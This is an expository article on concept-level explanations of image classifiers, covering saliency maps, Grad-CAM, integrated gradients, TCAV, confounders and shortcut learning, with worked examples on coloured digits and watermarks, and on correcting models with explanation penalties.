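# Concept-level explanations of neural network decisions and interventions on concepts

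## Heatmaps, concepts and confounders

A concept-level explanation describes a neural network's prediction through properties that a person can name, such as a colour, a shape or a clinical sign. Many such explanations concern image classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes. The more familiar explanation for an image classifier is a heatmap, which marks the pixels that influenced the prediction over the image itself. A heatmap can show that the network relied on a cube in the scene, but not whether it relied on the cube's shape or its grey colour. The difference is important if the cubes in the training images happened to be grey. Concept-level explanations are meant to answer such questions, and some also let a person change the model using the same concepts.

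### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The numbers then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero (2025), in *Concept-Based Interpretable Deep Learning*, write this step as

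$$h_{i+1} = \sigma(W_{i+1}h_i + b_{i+1})$$

where $h_0$ is the image, $W$ and $b$ are the weights and constants, and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The intermediate results $h_1, h_2, \dots$ are the network's activations.

Most of the early layers in an image classifier are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each location. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used a network typical of the period, with five convolutional layers (64 filters in the first and 256 in each of the others) followed by fully connected layers that mix information from all locations. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes,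 so the last layer produced one score $S_c$ for each class $c$. The softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by dividing each $\exp S_c$ by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. Explanation methods often use the scores instead of the probabilities, since the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" has fallen.

Training adjusts the network's weights until its scores agree with the labels. The network receives only images and labels, so nothing specifies which property of an image should decide the class.

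### Saliency maps

A saliency map, or heatmap, gives each pixel or region of an image a score for its influence on one prediction. There are many ways to compute this score.

The simplest is the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. For an image $I_0$, Simonyan and colleagues replace the complicated function $S_c$ with its best linear approximation near $I_0$. The coefficients of that approximation are the derivatives $w = \partial S_c/\partial I$ at $I_0$, and the map takes the largest of the three at each pixel:

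$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

with $k$ running over the colour channels. A high value at a pixel means that a small change there would move the class score quickly. The absolute value discards the direction of the movement, and the maximum discards the channel, so even this finest-grained of maps keeps no record of whether more red or less blue would have raised the score.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the measurement away from the pixels and made it at the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps respond to larger patterns such as object parts but still have a spatial layout. Their method has two steps. First, it gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight for class $c$, the average over all $Z$ locations of the derivative of the class score $y^c$:

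$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The weight estimates how much the score would rise if the activations in that feature map rose. The second step adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative results to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Each number in $L^c$ therefore measures how strongly the patterns found at one location, taken together, support class $c$. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those locations probably belong to other classes. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the networks they studied, and software enlarges it to cover the image. Because the map sums over $k$, it does not show which patterns contributed to a cell. If one feature map responds to grey surfaces and another to corners, the viewer sees only their total.

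Gradients have a further weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a network of one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, which would suggest that $x$ has no influence, although the output would be 0 without it. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence, usually a black image. It collects the gradient of the output $F$ at every point on the straight line between the two:

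$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-input example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the formula gives $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Each score is therefore one input's share of the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction, and it can be negative. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

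Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign the entire output to $x_1$, while Shapley-Shubik, a method from cost-sharing theory, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between the two is somewhat subjective. Several proofs show that a set of axioms singles out integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The attributions also depend on the baseline, because an input equal to its baseline value always scores zero. With a black baseline, for example, a black pixel can never receive credit.

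The formula works equally well when its inputs are concept scores instead of pixels, and each number then belongs to a named concept.

### Where a network can hold a concept

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that maps an input to a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). For photographs, "striped" is one such function. The paper also splits the classifier at a chosen layer into $h$, which turns the image into activations $z$, and $g$, which turns those activations into a prediction. Researchers have looked for concepts, or put them, in three places.

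One is a concept vector, a direction in the activations of an ordinary trained network. If images with stripes produce activations that lie further along a direction $w$ than images without stripes do, then the threshold $\langle w, z\rangle + \beta > 0$ detects stripes. This shows that information about stripes is available in the activations, but $g$ may not use it, so a separate measurement is needed to establish whether the class score changes along $w$.

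In a concept bottleneck model, each concept is a named score for the whole image. The designer chooses $k$ concepts, trains $h$ to output one score for each, and gives $g$ only those scores, so anything that influences the label has to pass through them.

The third place is a table with one row for each object in the scene and one column for each attribute, such as shape, colour, size and material. When a scene contains several objects, whole-image scores don't show which attributes belong to which object. A picture of a grey cube and a red sphere gets a 1 for "grey", "cube", "red" and "sphere", and so does a picture of a red cube and a grey sphere. The table distinguishes the two scenes because it records each object's colour and shape in the same row.

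Any list of concepts may omit part of what the network uses. Kůr and colleagues measure this omission as the smallest average error that any function of the concept representations could achieve in reproducing the original model's outputs. If the error is zero, the concepts contain everything needed to recover the predictions, but if it is large, even a readable explanation based on them covers only part of the decision.

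### Confounders and shortcuts

The word "confounder" has two meanings, which can refer to different things in the same example. In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) defines it as a variable that influences both the predictor and the outcome and so creates a non-causal association between them. Epidemiologists long used a looser test that counted any variable associated with both the exposure and the outcome. According to *Statistical Analysis in the German National Cohort (NAKO)*, a definition based on causal diagrams is about to replace it. Under this definition, a confounder is a variable that can close a "backdoor path", a connection between exposure and outcome other than the effect of one on the other.

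Machine-learning researchers mostly use "confounder" for the misleading feature itself. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give every image a "confounder label" that records whether it has a watermark, or which of two background colours it has. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates the difference between this sense and the causal one with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. A bird's bodily characteristics influence where it lives and also determine its class, so they are the confounder in the causal sense, even though the classifier should use them. In the machine-learning sense, the confounder is the water. The survey recommends keeping the word for the causal meaning, but the experimental literature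 on correcting classifiers largely uses it for the misleading feature. From here on, a confounder is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the rule the model should learn.

A shortcut is a decision rule in a model that relies on a confounder, which is a feature of the data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Other authors call the same behaviour a Clever Hans effect, after the horse that seemed to answer questions but was reading people's faces.

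Whether a feature counts as a confounder depends on the task. If the task were to sort the bird photographs by habitat, the water would be evidence and the bird would be the confounder. The link between a confounder and a label can exist in the world, as it does between water and waterbirds, or arise by accident during data collection, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. Models tend to adopt the shortcut when it is easier to learn than the intended rule, or when the relevant features are noisier than the misleading ones.

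The position of a confounder makes a large difference to explanations. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) contrasts two altered versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In Decoy-MNIST the confounder is a coloured spot in the corner of the image. Because the spot and the digit occupy different pixels, the confounder is spatially separable, and a person can correct the model by marking the corner as irrelevant. In ColorMNIST the confounder is the colour of the digit, which occupies the same pixels as its shape. This confounder is spatially inseparable, so feedback about which pixels to use cannot correct the model.

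### Changing the model and changing the world

Suppose that a bottleneck model computes its class score as a weighted sum of concept scores, $S = v_1c_1 + \dots + v_kc_k$, and that $c_1$ stands for "grey". A user who sees that the network has mistaken a blue cube for a grey one can set $c_1$ to 0 and recompute the label. This changes the concept's value for that image only, and grey still counts towards the score of later images. If the user decides that grey should never have mattered, they can instead set the weight $v_1$ to 0, which changes the concept's role in the model and so affects every image.

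Larger models seldom have a single weight that can be deleted to remove an unwanted concept, so researchers may retrain them with a penalty on explanations that cite it. Stammer and colleagues let such a correction apply to one example, to all examples of a class or to the whole data set, as in the rule "never focus on the color to make your decision".

Neither kind of change alters the thing in the picture. If a doctor lowers a model's score for bone spurs, the model may predict a milder grade of arthritis, but the patient's knee stays the same. The edit shows what the model would predict from the new concept values. Even an accurate classifier may not show what would happen to the patient if a surgeon removed the spurs, which is a causal question about the world. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, gives the standard reason. If a hidden common cause produces both $x$ and $y$, then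 $x$ can predict $y$ well even though intervening on $x$ would leave $y$ unchanged.

### How to test for a shortcut

Developers normally split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. Accidental correlations in the training part also appear in the test part, so a network that relies on such a shortcut still does well on the test. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. Every training image showed stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location. All three pass a test on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers controlled for location, their network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned the location rule.

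The standard test therefore compares a model's accuracy on data that contain the confounder with its accuracy on data in which researchers have broken the confounder's link with the label. High accuracy on the first set and low accuracy on the second indicate a shortcut.

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how the gap grows. Shape determines which of two labels applies, and colour agrees with the label with probability $p$ in training but $1-p$ in the test, which reverses the link. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.98, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model climbs toward 99% on the training data and drops to 14% on the reversed data. A predictor restricted to shape stays near 85% on both. It scores lower in training because it ignores colour, which was useful there. Guessing would give 50% on the reversed data, so the ordinary model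 must still be following the link between colour and label that it learned in training. A rule based on colour alone would score just 2%, which suggests that shape still had some influence. The meaning of the test score therefore depends on how the researchers break the link. If they had shuffled the colours at random, the colour-only rule would have scored 50%.

The inference also depends on the two data sets being alike in other respects. If the second set is also blurrier, or comes from a different camera, the drop may have another cause. An artificial data set can rule this out by design, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from coloured digits and computer-generated scenes.

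Real data sets often have too few images that break the link between the class and the confounder. Delzer and Bender divide each data set into groups by class and confounder, for example waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. If 98% of the images have the expected background, a model that uses only the background reaches 98% accuracy overall but misclassifies every image in the remaining groups. In their experiments, the validation data, which developers use to choose between models, contained so few images from these minority groups that the choice became unreliable. Forming the groups also requires knowing what the confounder is.

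## Coloured digits: what a heatmap leaves out

ColorMNIST, the collection of handwritten digits in which colour is the confounder, is simple enough to show what a heatmap omits. It holds 70,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels. In the training set each digit has its own colour, so all the nines share one. The test set shuffles or inverts this assignment. Stammer and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. It classified 100% of the training images correctly but only 23% of the test images.

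A rule based on colour alone would score about 10% if the test colours were random and 0% if every digit had another digit's colour, so shape seems to have had some influence here too.

Stammer and colleagues then computed a Grad-CAM map for one of the errors, a zero that the network classified as a nine. The zero had the same colour as the nines in the training set. The map's high values lay on the digit, where the evidence should be. A viewer who did not know the training colours could not tell from the map why the network had chosen "nine", and might well think it had confused the zero with the loop of a nine.

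### Two models with the same heatmap

A smaller example shows why we cannot determine from a heatmap whether a model uses shape or colour. Suppose a scene contains one object, a grey cube, and a network's last convolutional layer has two feature maps. The first is 1 where there is a cube and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 1 where there is a grey surface and 0 elsewhere. Model A computes its class score by summing the cube map over all locations, while model B sums the grey map. Both models give the scene a score of 1.

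In model A, Grad-CAM gives the cube map a weight of 1 and the grey map a weight of 0, because the score does not depend on grey. In model B the weights are the other way round. The weighted sums at the object's location are therefore:

$$L_A = 1\cdot 1 + 0\cdot 1 = 1, \qquad L_B = 0\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 1 = 1$$

Both maps are zero everywhere else. Their values are identical, so a finer resolution or a better colour scale would not help. The weights contained the answer, but the sum removed it. In a real network, showing the user the weights would not be enough, because the feature maps have no names.

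If someone recolours the cube blue, the cube map keeps its value of 1 and the grey map drops to 0. Only now do the models differ:

| Model | Score for the grey cube | Heatmap value at the object | Score after recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (responds to cubes) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (responds to grey) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A heatmap of the recoloured scene would also differ between the models. But whoever recolours the object must already suspect that its colour matters, and many other properties could be responsible, such as size, material and texture. A concept-level explanation would give the pair (1, 0) or (0, 1) directly, if its list of concepts includes the right ones.

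### Whether a heatmap depends on the model

The example assumes that the heatmap at least reflects the model's weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests and showed that some popular heatmap methods do not meet even this requirement.

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. After each step the researchers recompute the heatmap and compare it with the original. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend on what the network learned. A variant randomises one layer at a time, leaving the others intact. The second test trains one network on the correct labels and another on shuffled labels. The network trained on shuffled labels can only memorise its training images, so it reaches over 95% accuracy on them but performs at chance on new ones. A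 heatmap that looks the same for both networks does not reflect the relation between images and labels.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and on smaller networks that classify digits and clothing. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, gave nearly the same map even after all the weights were randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map, did too.

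In the integrated gradients maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar when they ignored the signs of the scores, but with the signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The maps thus still showed which pixels had large scores, but no longer showed whether those pixels counted for or against the class.

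One reason is that, with a black baseline, a digit's black background scores zero whatever the weights are, so the map takes the digit's shape for almost any network. Convolution has a similar effect. Adebayo and colleagues showed that, in a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter positions are active. The pattern of active positions is constant within a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even with random weights. An edge detector, which uses no model, produces very similar pictures.

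The tests are open to dispute. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports the same outcome for two ways of drawing the random weights, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) cautions that results can depend on the randomisation technique. In its experiments, every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation. It also suggests that random weights make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, a map may change partly because of this noise, so passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and compares the maps with two correlation measures, one of which shows more similarity than the other.

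Passing the weight-randomisation test would be of little use for coloured digits. Grad-CAM passed, yet it gave models A and B the same map. Randomising either model's weights would change its map, but that does not help to distinguish two features in the same place.

A map's appearance is no better guide, because a cleaner map can still combine colour and shape in a single number. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) kept the explanation methods the same and changed how the classifier was trained. Training on images with small, deliberately misleading changes made the maps sparser, and a smoothing filter inside the network made them more coherent. In a study with 65 participants, people rated the smoothed maps as more sufficient and more trustworthy.

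### Measuring faithfulness by deletion

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it marks only the regions that influence the model's output, and all of them. A common test is to delete regions from most to least important on the heatmap and record the model's confidence after each step. A faster fall in confidence indicates a more faithful map. The score is the area under the confidence curve, and a lower score is better.

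Deleting part of an image requires putting something else in its place. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined how much this choice matters. They trained a classifier to label breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The data set contained 1,022 scans, including 116 for testing. The classifier was a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses "attention" weights to combine information between them. They compared seven kinds of saliency map and four ways of deleting a patch: painting it black, painting it white, filling it with the darkest value in the scan, and blocking attention to it so that it dropped out of the computation.

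With black patches, the methods scored almost the same as random deletion. Random deletion scored 0.355, Grad-CAM 0.347 and HiResCAM, a refinement of Grad-CAM, 0.358, which is slightly worse than random. When Poolpol and colleagues blocked attention instead, random deletion scored 0.512, HiResCAM 0.417 and Grad-CAM 0.336. The ranking of the top methods also varied. Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients, narrowly beat Grad-CAM with black patches, lost to it with white ones and tied with it under attention blocking.

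The classifier's confidence dropped no matter which patches were blacked out first, probably because the black patches were far darker than anything in the scans and it had never received such input. A deletion test with these patches therefore measures the classifier's reaction to unfamiliar images as well as the quality of the heatmap. Blocking attention avoids the problem, but it works only for networks that use attention.

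The comparison between methods is also uneven, because some maps explain the score of one class while others, such as those made from attention weights alone, are the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, so part of its advantage came from its maps being specific to one class. The classifier reached only 57% accuracy, and the rankings may not carry over to stronger models. Even so, the dependence on the replacement is a reason to be cautious about any single faithfulness score.

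Deletion cannot distinguish models A and B either. Removing the patch that contains the grey cube takes away both the cube and the grey, so both models' scores fall from 1 to 0. Both heatmaps would get the best possible mark for faithfulness.

### Tags, watermarks and the case for heatmaps

The best argument for heatmaps is that they can reveal confounders that occupy their own pixels. In the standard example, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. The heatmap highlighted a photographer's tag in the horse pictures. The tag was much more common in one class than the other, so the classifier could use it as a shortcut.

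Here the location of the evidence is informative because a tag is not part of a horse. The viewer doesn't need a list of concepts or any prior suspicion about tags. This is an advantage over the recolouring test, which requires someone to think of colour first. A user study of hidden confounders addresses the separate question of how often people find confounders that nobody has told them about.

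Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, questioned what such a heatmap proves. A tag is bright and has sharp edges, so a method that favours visually prominent features would highlight it even if the network had not learned to use it. To test whether the highlighting came from learned use or visual prominence, they prepared three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. The third version had no watermarks.

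Clark and colleagues trained 25 networks on each version, with five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image of one class gets a higher score for that class than a randomly chosen image of the other. The networks trained on confounded data learned a shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.92 on confounded test data but fell to 0.79 on balanced data. The networks trained on balanced data scored 0.89 on both.

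If heatmaps revealed the shortcut, the first group of networks should give the watermark much more importance than the second. Clark and colleagues measured this by dividing the average importance of a watermark pixel by that of a pixel anywhere in the image:

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the absolute attribution of pixel $i$, averaged over the colour channels, $W$ is the set of watermark pixels and $D$ is the number of pixels in the image. The ratio was around 2 for images with a watermark and around 1 for the same images without it. This held for all five attribution methods tested, including integrated gradients and two forms of LRP, and for all three training versions. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the training data were confounded or balanced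 explained only 2% to 3%. The raw brightness of the image, used as if it were a heatmap, gave similar results, with the watermark explaining 51% of the variation in the ratio.

Part of the effect comes from how computers encode colour. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that bright pixels had low values and dark ones had high values, which preserves all the information in the picture. Integrated gradients then assigned the watermark less importance than the same area without it, whether the network was trained on confounded or balanced data. The method multiplies the gradient by the distance from a baseline of zero, so bright pixels tend to receive more importance in the usual encoding but not in the inverted one. Two of the five methods still assigned more importance to the watermark, which suggests that they respond more to its edges.

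A second experiment used a confounder that cannot be separated by location. Clark and colleagues darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures in a set of 30,000 photographs. The AUROC of networks trained on these data fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class. Attributions were available separately for hue, lightness and saturation, so in principle they could have identified lightness as the cause. But for four of the five methods, the importance of the lightness channel followed the brightness of the test image regardless of how the network had been trained. Only deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backpropagation, gave lightness more importance in both dark and bright images when lightness had been informative in training. Splitting an attribution by property is therefore not enough if the score mostly measures how large the input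 values are.

The ratio may discard the part of the explanation that depends most on the model, because it uses absolute values, and in the randomisation tests it was the signs of integrated gradients that changed with the weights. Importance on an uninformative watermark is also not necessarily a mistake, since a network trained on balanced data may use the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the animal underneath. The watermark received the most importance in networks that had never encountered one, but it also lowered their AUROC, from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half the images had watermarks. Clark and colleagues tested one small convolutional design with default settings and did not test Grad-CAM.

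The horse tag is still a good example of how a heatmap can give reason to suspect a shortcut. But the new evidence undermines the inference from "the map highlights the tag" to "the network learned the tag as a shortcut". That inference requires further checks, such as counting the tags in each class and testing the network on pictures with the tag removed or added. In the cat and dog experiment, the drop in AUROC clearly revealed the shortcut, while the heatmaps of the two groups of networks were hard to tell apart.

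### Correcting a model with a mask

A person who knows that a region is irrelevant can use this in training. In explanatory interactive learning, the person sees the model's prediction with an explanation and may correct either. If the explanation is a heatmap, the person corrects it with a mask that marks the pixels the model should not use.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned such masks into a term of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For images $n$, classes $k$ and input values $d$, it reads

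$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(m_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual loss, which is small when the network gives the correct class ($y_{nk}=1$) a high probability $\hat y_{nk}$. The second term penalises the network if a small change to an input that the person has marked as irrelevant would alter its log probabilities. The mask $m_{nd}$ is 1 for marked inputs and 0 for all others. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. Ross and colleagues penalise irrelevant inputs instead of rewarding relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient of a relevant input should be.

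A model with two inputs illustrates the effect. Let $p$ be the shade of a corner patch and $s$ a measure of a digit's shape, and let the log-odds of one of two classes be $ap + bs$. If both inputs predict the label in training, the first term of the loss does not favour $b$ over $a$. With $p$ marked as irrelevant, the second term adds $\lambda_1(1-2\hat y)^2a^2$ for each image. When a prediction is confident, $\hat y$ is near 0 or 1 and the factor $(1-2\hat y)^2$ is close to 1, so the penalty is small only if $a$ is small, while there is no such penalty on $b$.

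Ross and colleagues tried this on Decoy-MNIST, where every image has a grey patch of 4 by 4 pixels in a random corner. In training, the patch's shade is $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so a three gets 180 and a seven gets 80, but in the test set the shades are random. A simple network that reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary MNIST reached 99.6% on the decoy training images but only 55% on the test images. In one case it classified a seven as a three, and the gradient map highlighted the patch as the cause. When the researchers masked the patches during training, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

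They knew where every patch was, so making the masks took no extra work. In another experiment, on tiny artificial images with two equally valid rules, they tested how many masks it takes to move a network from one rule to the other. About 1,000 masks, or 5% of the images, were enough, and 50 were enough if every training batch included some images with masks. The strength of the penalty, $\lambda_1$, is harder to choose, because validation accuracy is a poor guide if the validation data contain the same confounder. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the first two terms of the loss roughly equal in size.

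They also describe a procedure for when nobody has supplied a mask. They train a network, mask the inputs with the largest gradients, train a second network under that penalty, and repeat. An expert then chooses among the resulting networks. On Decoy-MNIST, one repetition was enough to restore normal accuracy, because blocking the patches left the digits available.

### Why no mask removes the colour

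For ColorMNIST the person would have to mark the colour while leaving the shape unmarked. Each input value, however, contains both. If $s_p$ is the strength of the pen stroke at pixel $p$ and $u_c$ is the amount of red, green or blue in the digit's colour, then the input at that pixel and channel is

$$x_{pc} = s_p\,u_c$$

A mask over the digit discourages the network from using the pixels that form its shape. The colour rule does not need the background, so masking the background has no effect on it. Masking a whole colour channel is no better. If the network can use only the green channel, a pure red digit disappears, but the network still gets some colour information from how green the other digits are.

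The chain rule shows what a successful correction would have to do. For any output $F$ of the network, the effect of changing the colour while keeping the stroke fixed is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial u_c} = \sum_p s_p\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{pc}}$$

If a network ignores colour, this sum is zero, but the individual derivatives can still be large if they cancel. For example, a network that compares two pixels of the stroke may respond to a change in either one but not to an equal change in both. The mask penalises the square of each derivative separately, so it would suppress that comparison too. A penalty on the sum would target only the colour, but someone would first have to specify what a change of colour is, and the correction would then concern a concept instead of a region. Ross and colleagues note that masks are hard to specify when single inputs, such as pixels, mean little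 to the user.

Penalties of this general kind have had limited success on the coloured digits. Stammer and colleagues cite one by Rieger and colleagues (2020), which penalised a different type of explanation and reached 31% accuracy on the test set with inverted colours. A more direct remedy is to add counterexamples, digits in other colours, to the training set so that colour no longer predicts the label. This is easy when a computer has coloured the digits, but with photographs someone has to find or produce pictures that differ only in the confounder.

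## Hospital tags and blurred backgrounds: searching for an unknown confounder

A person can mask a region or add counterexamples only after identifying the confounder, and developers often don't know what it is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag in the images, but nobody has told her about it. They tested whether explanations would help someone in her position find the problem. These included heatmaps and TCAV, a method that explains predictions through concepts.

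### Measuring sensitivity to a concept

A gradient map measures how a class score responds to a change in each pixel. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measured how the score responds to a change in a concept. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), works without retraining the network, and the user can choose any concept for which they can find examples.

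Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score. They collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues found that 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough. The network processes both sets up to a chosen layer, and a linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in many dimensions. The concept activation vector $v$ is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped examples.

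The next step uses pictures of zebras. Let $f(x)$ be the activations for picture $x$, and let $h_k$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class $k$. The directional derivative

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_k(f(x)+\epsilon v)-h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v$$

is positive if a small step in the "striped" direction raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of pictures in the class, $X_k$, for which this happens:

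$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x\in X_k : S(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

For example, take a layer with only two activations, a concept vector $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and five zebra pictures:

| Gradient of the zebra score | Product with $v$ | Positive? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00 | yes |
| (−1, 0.2) | −0.60 + 0.16 = −0.44 | no |
| (0.5, −0.1) | 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22 | yes |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.12 + 0.72 = 0.84 | yes |
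| (−0.3, −0.4) | −0.18 − 0.32 = −0.50 | no |

Three of the five products are positive, so the score is 0.6.

A single score like this could be meaningless, because a classifier trained to separate two random sets of pictures also produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected from a random direction. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test.

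To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture, varying the share of wrong captions between networks. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to measure how far each relied on the picture itself. For cabs, both this accuracy and the TCAV score for the picture were high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose with the share of wrong captions. When 50 people tried to judge from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

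Another test used a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. TCAV gave a type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 a relatively high score for grade 1. This was consistent with the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate, and the doctor who reviewed the result said she would like to tell the model to give the sign less importance for grade 1. TCAV could not make that change. In both tests, the researchers already had a short list of concepts worth checking.

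### What the TCAV score leaves out

The TCAV score uses only the signs of the products, not their sizes. If all five gradients in the table were a hundred times smaller, the score would still be 0.6, although the concept would have hardly any effect. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on adversarial attacks against concept-based tools, describes a version that averages the products instead, which gives 0.224 in the example. Neither version shows what would happen if the stripes disappeared completely, because a derivative describes only the effect of a very small change.

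Correlated concepts are a more serious problem in the search for confounders. For example, models A and B from the coloured-digits discussion have identical heatmaps for a grey cube, although model A's class score responds to cubes and model B's to grey surfaces. The totals of their two feature maps can be treated as a layer with the activations (cube, grey). For every image, the gradient of the class score is then (1, 0) for model A and (0, 1) for model B.

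One simple way to get a concept vector is to average the activations of the concept examples and subtract the average for the random examples. Suppose a quarter of the random images contain a cube and none contains anything grey, so their average is (0.25, 0). If a quarter of the grey examples also contain a cube, their average is (0.25, 1), and the vector for "grey" is (0, 1). Its product with the gradient is 1 for model B and 0 for model A, so TCAV distinguishes the two models, which the heatmap could not do.

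Now suppose every grey example is a cube. The average becomes (1, 1) and the difference becomes (0.75, 1), which scales to (0.6, 0.8). The products are 0.6 for model A and 0.8 for model B. Both models get the maximum TCAV score for "grey", although model A ignores colour. Repeating the procedure with new random images would not help, because the product would stay positive almost every time.

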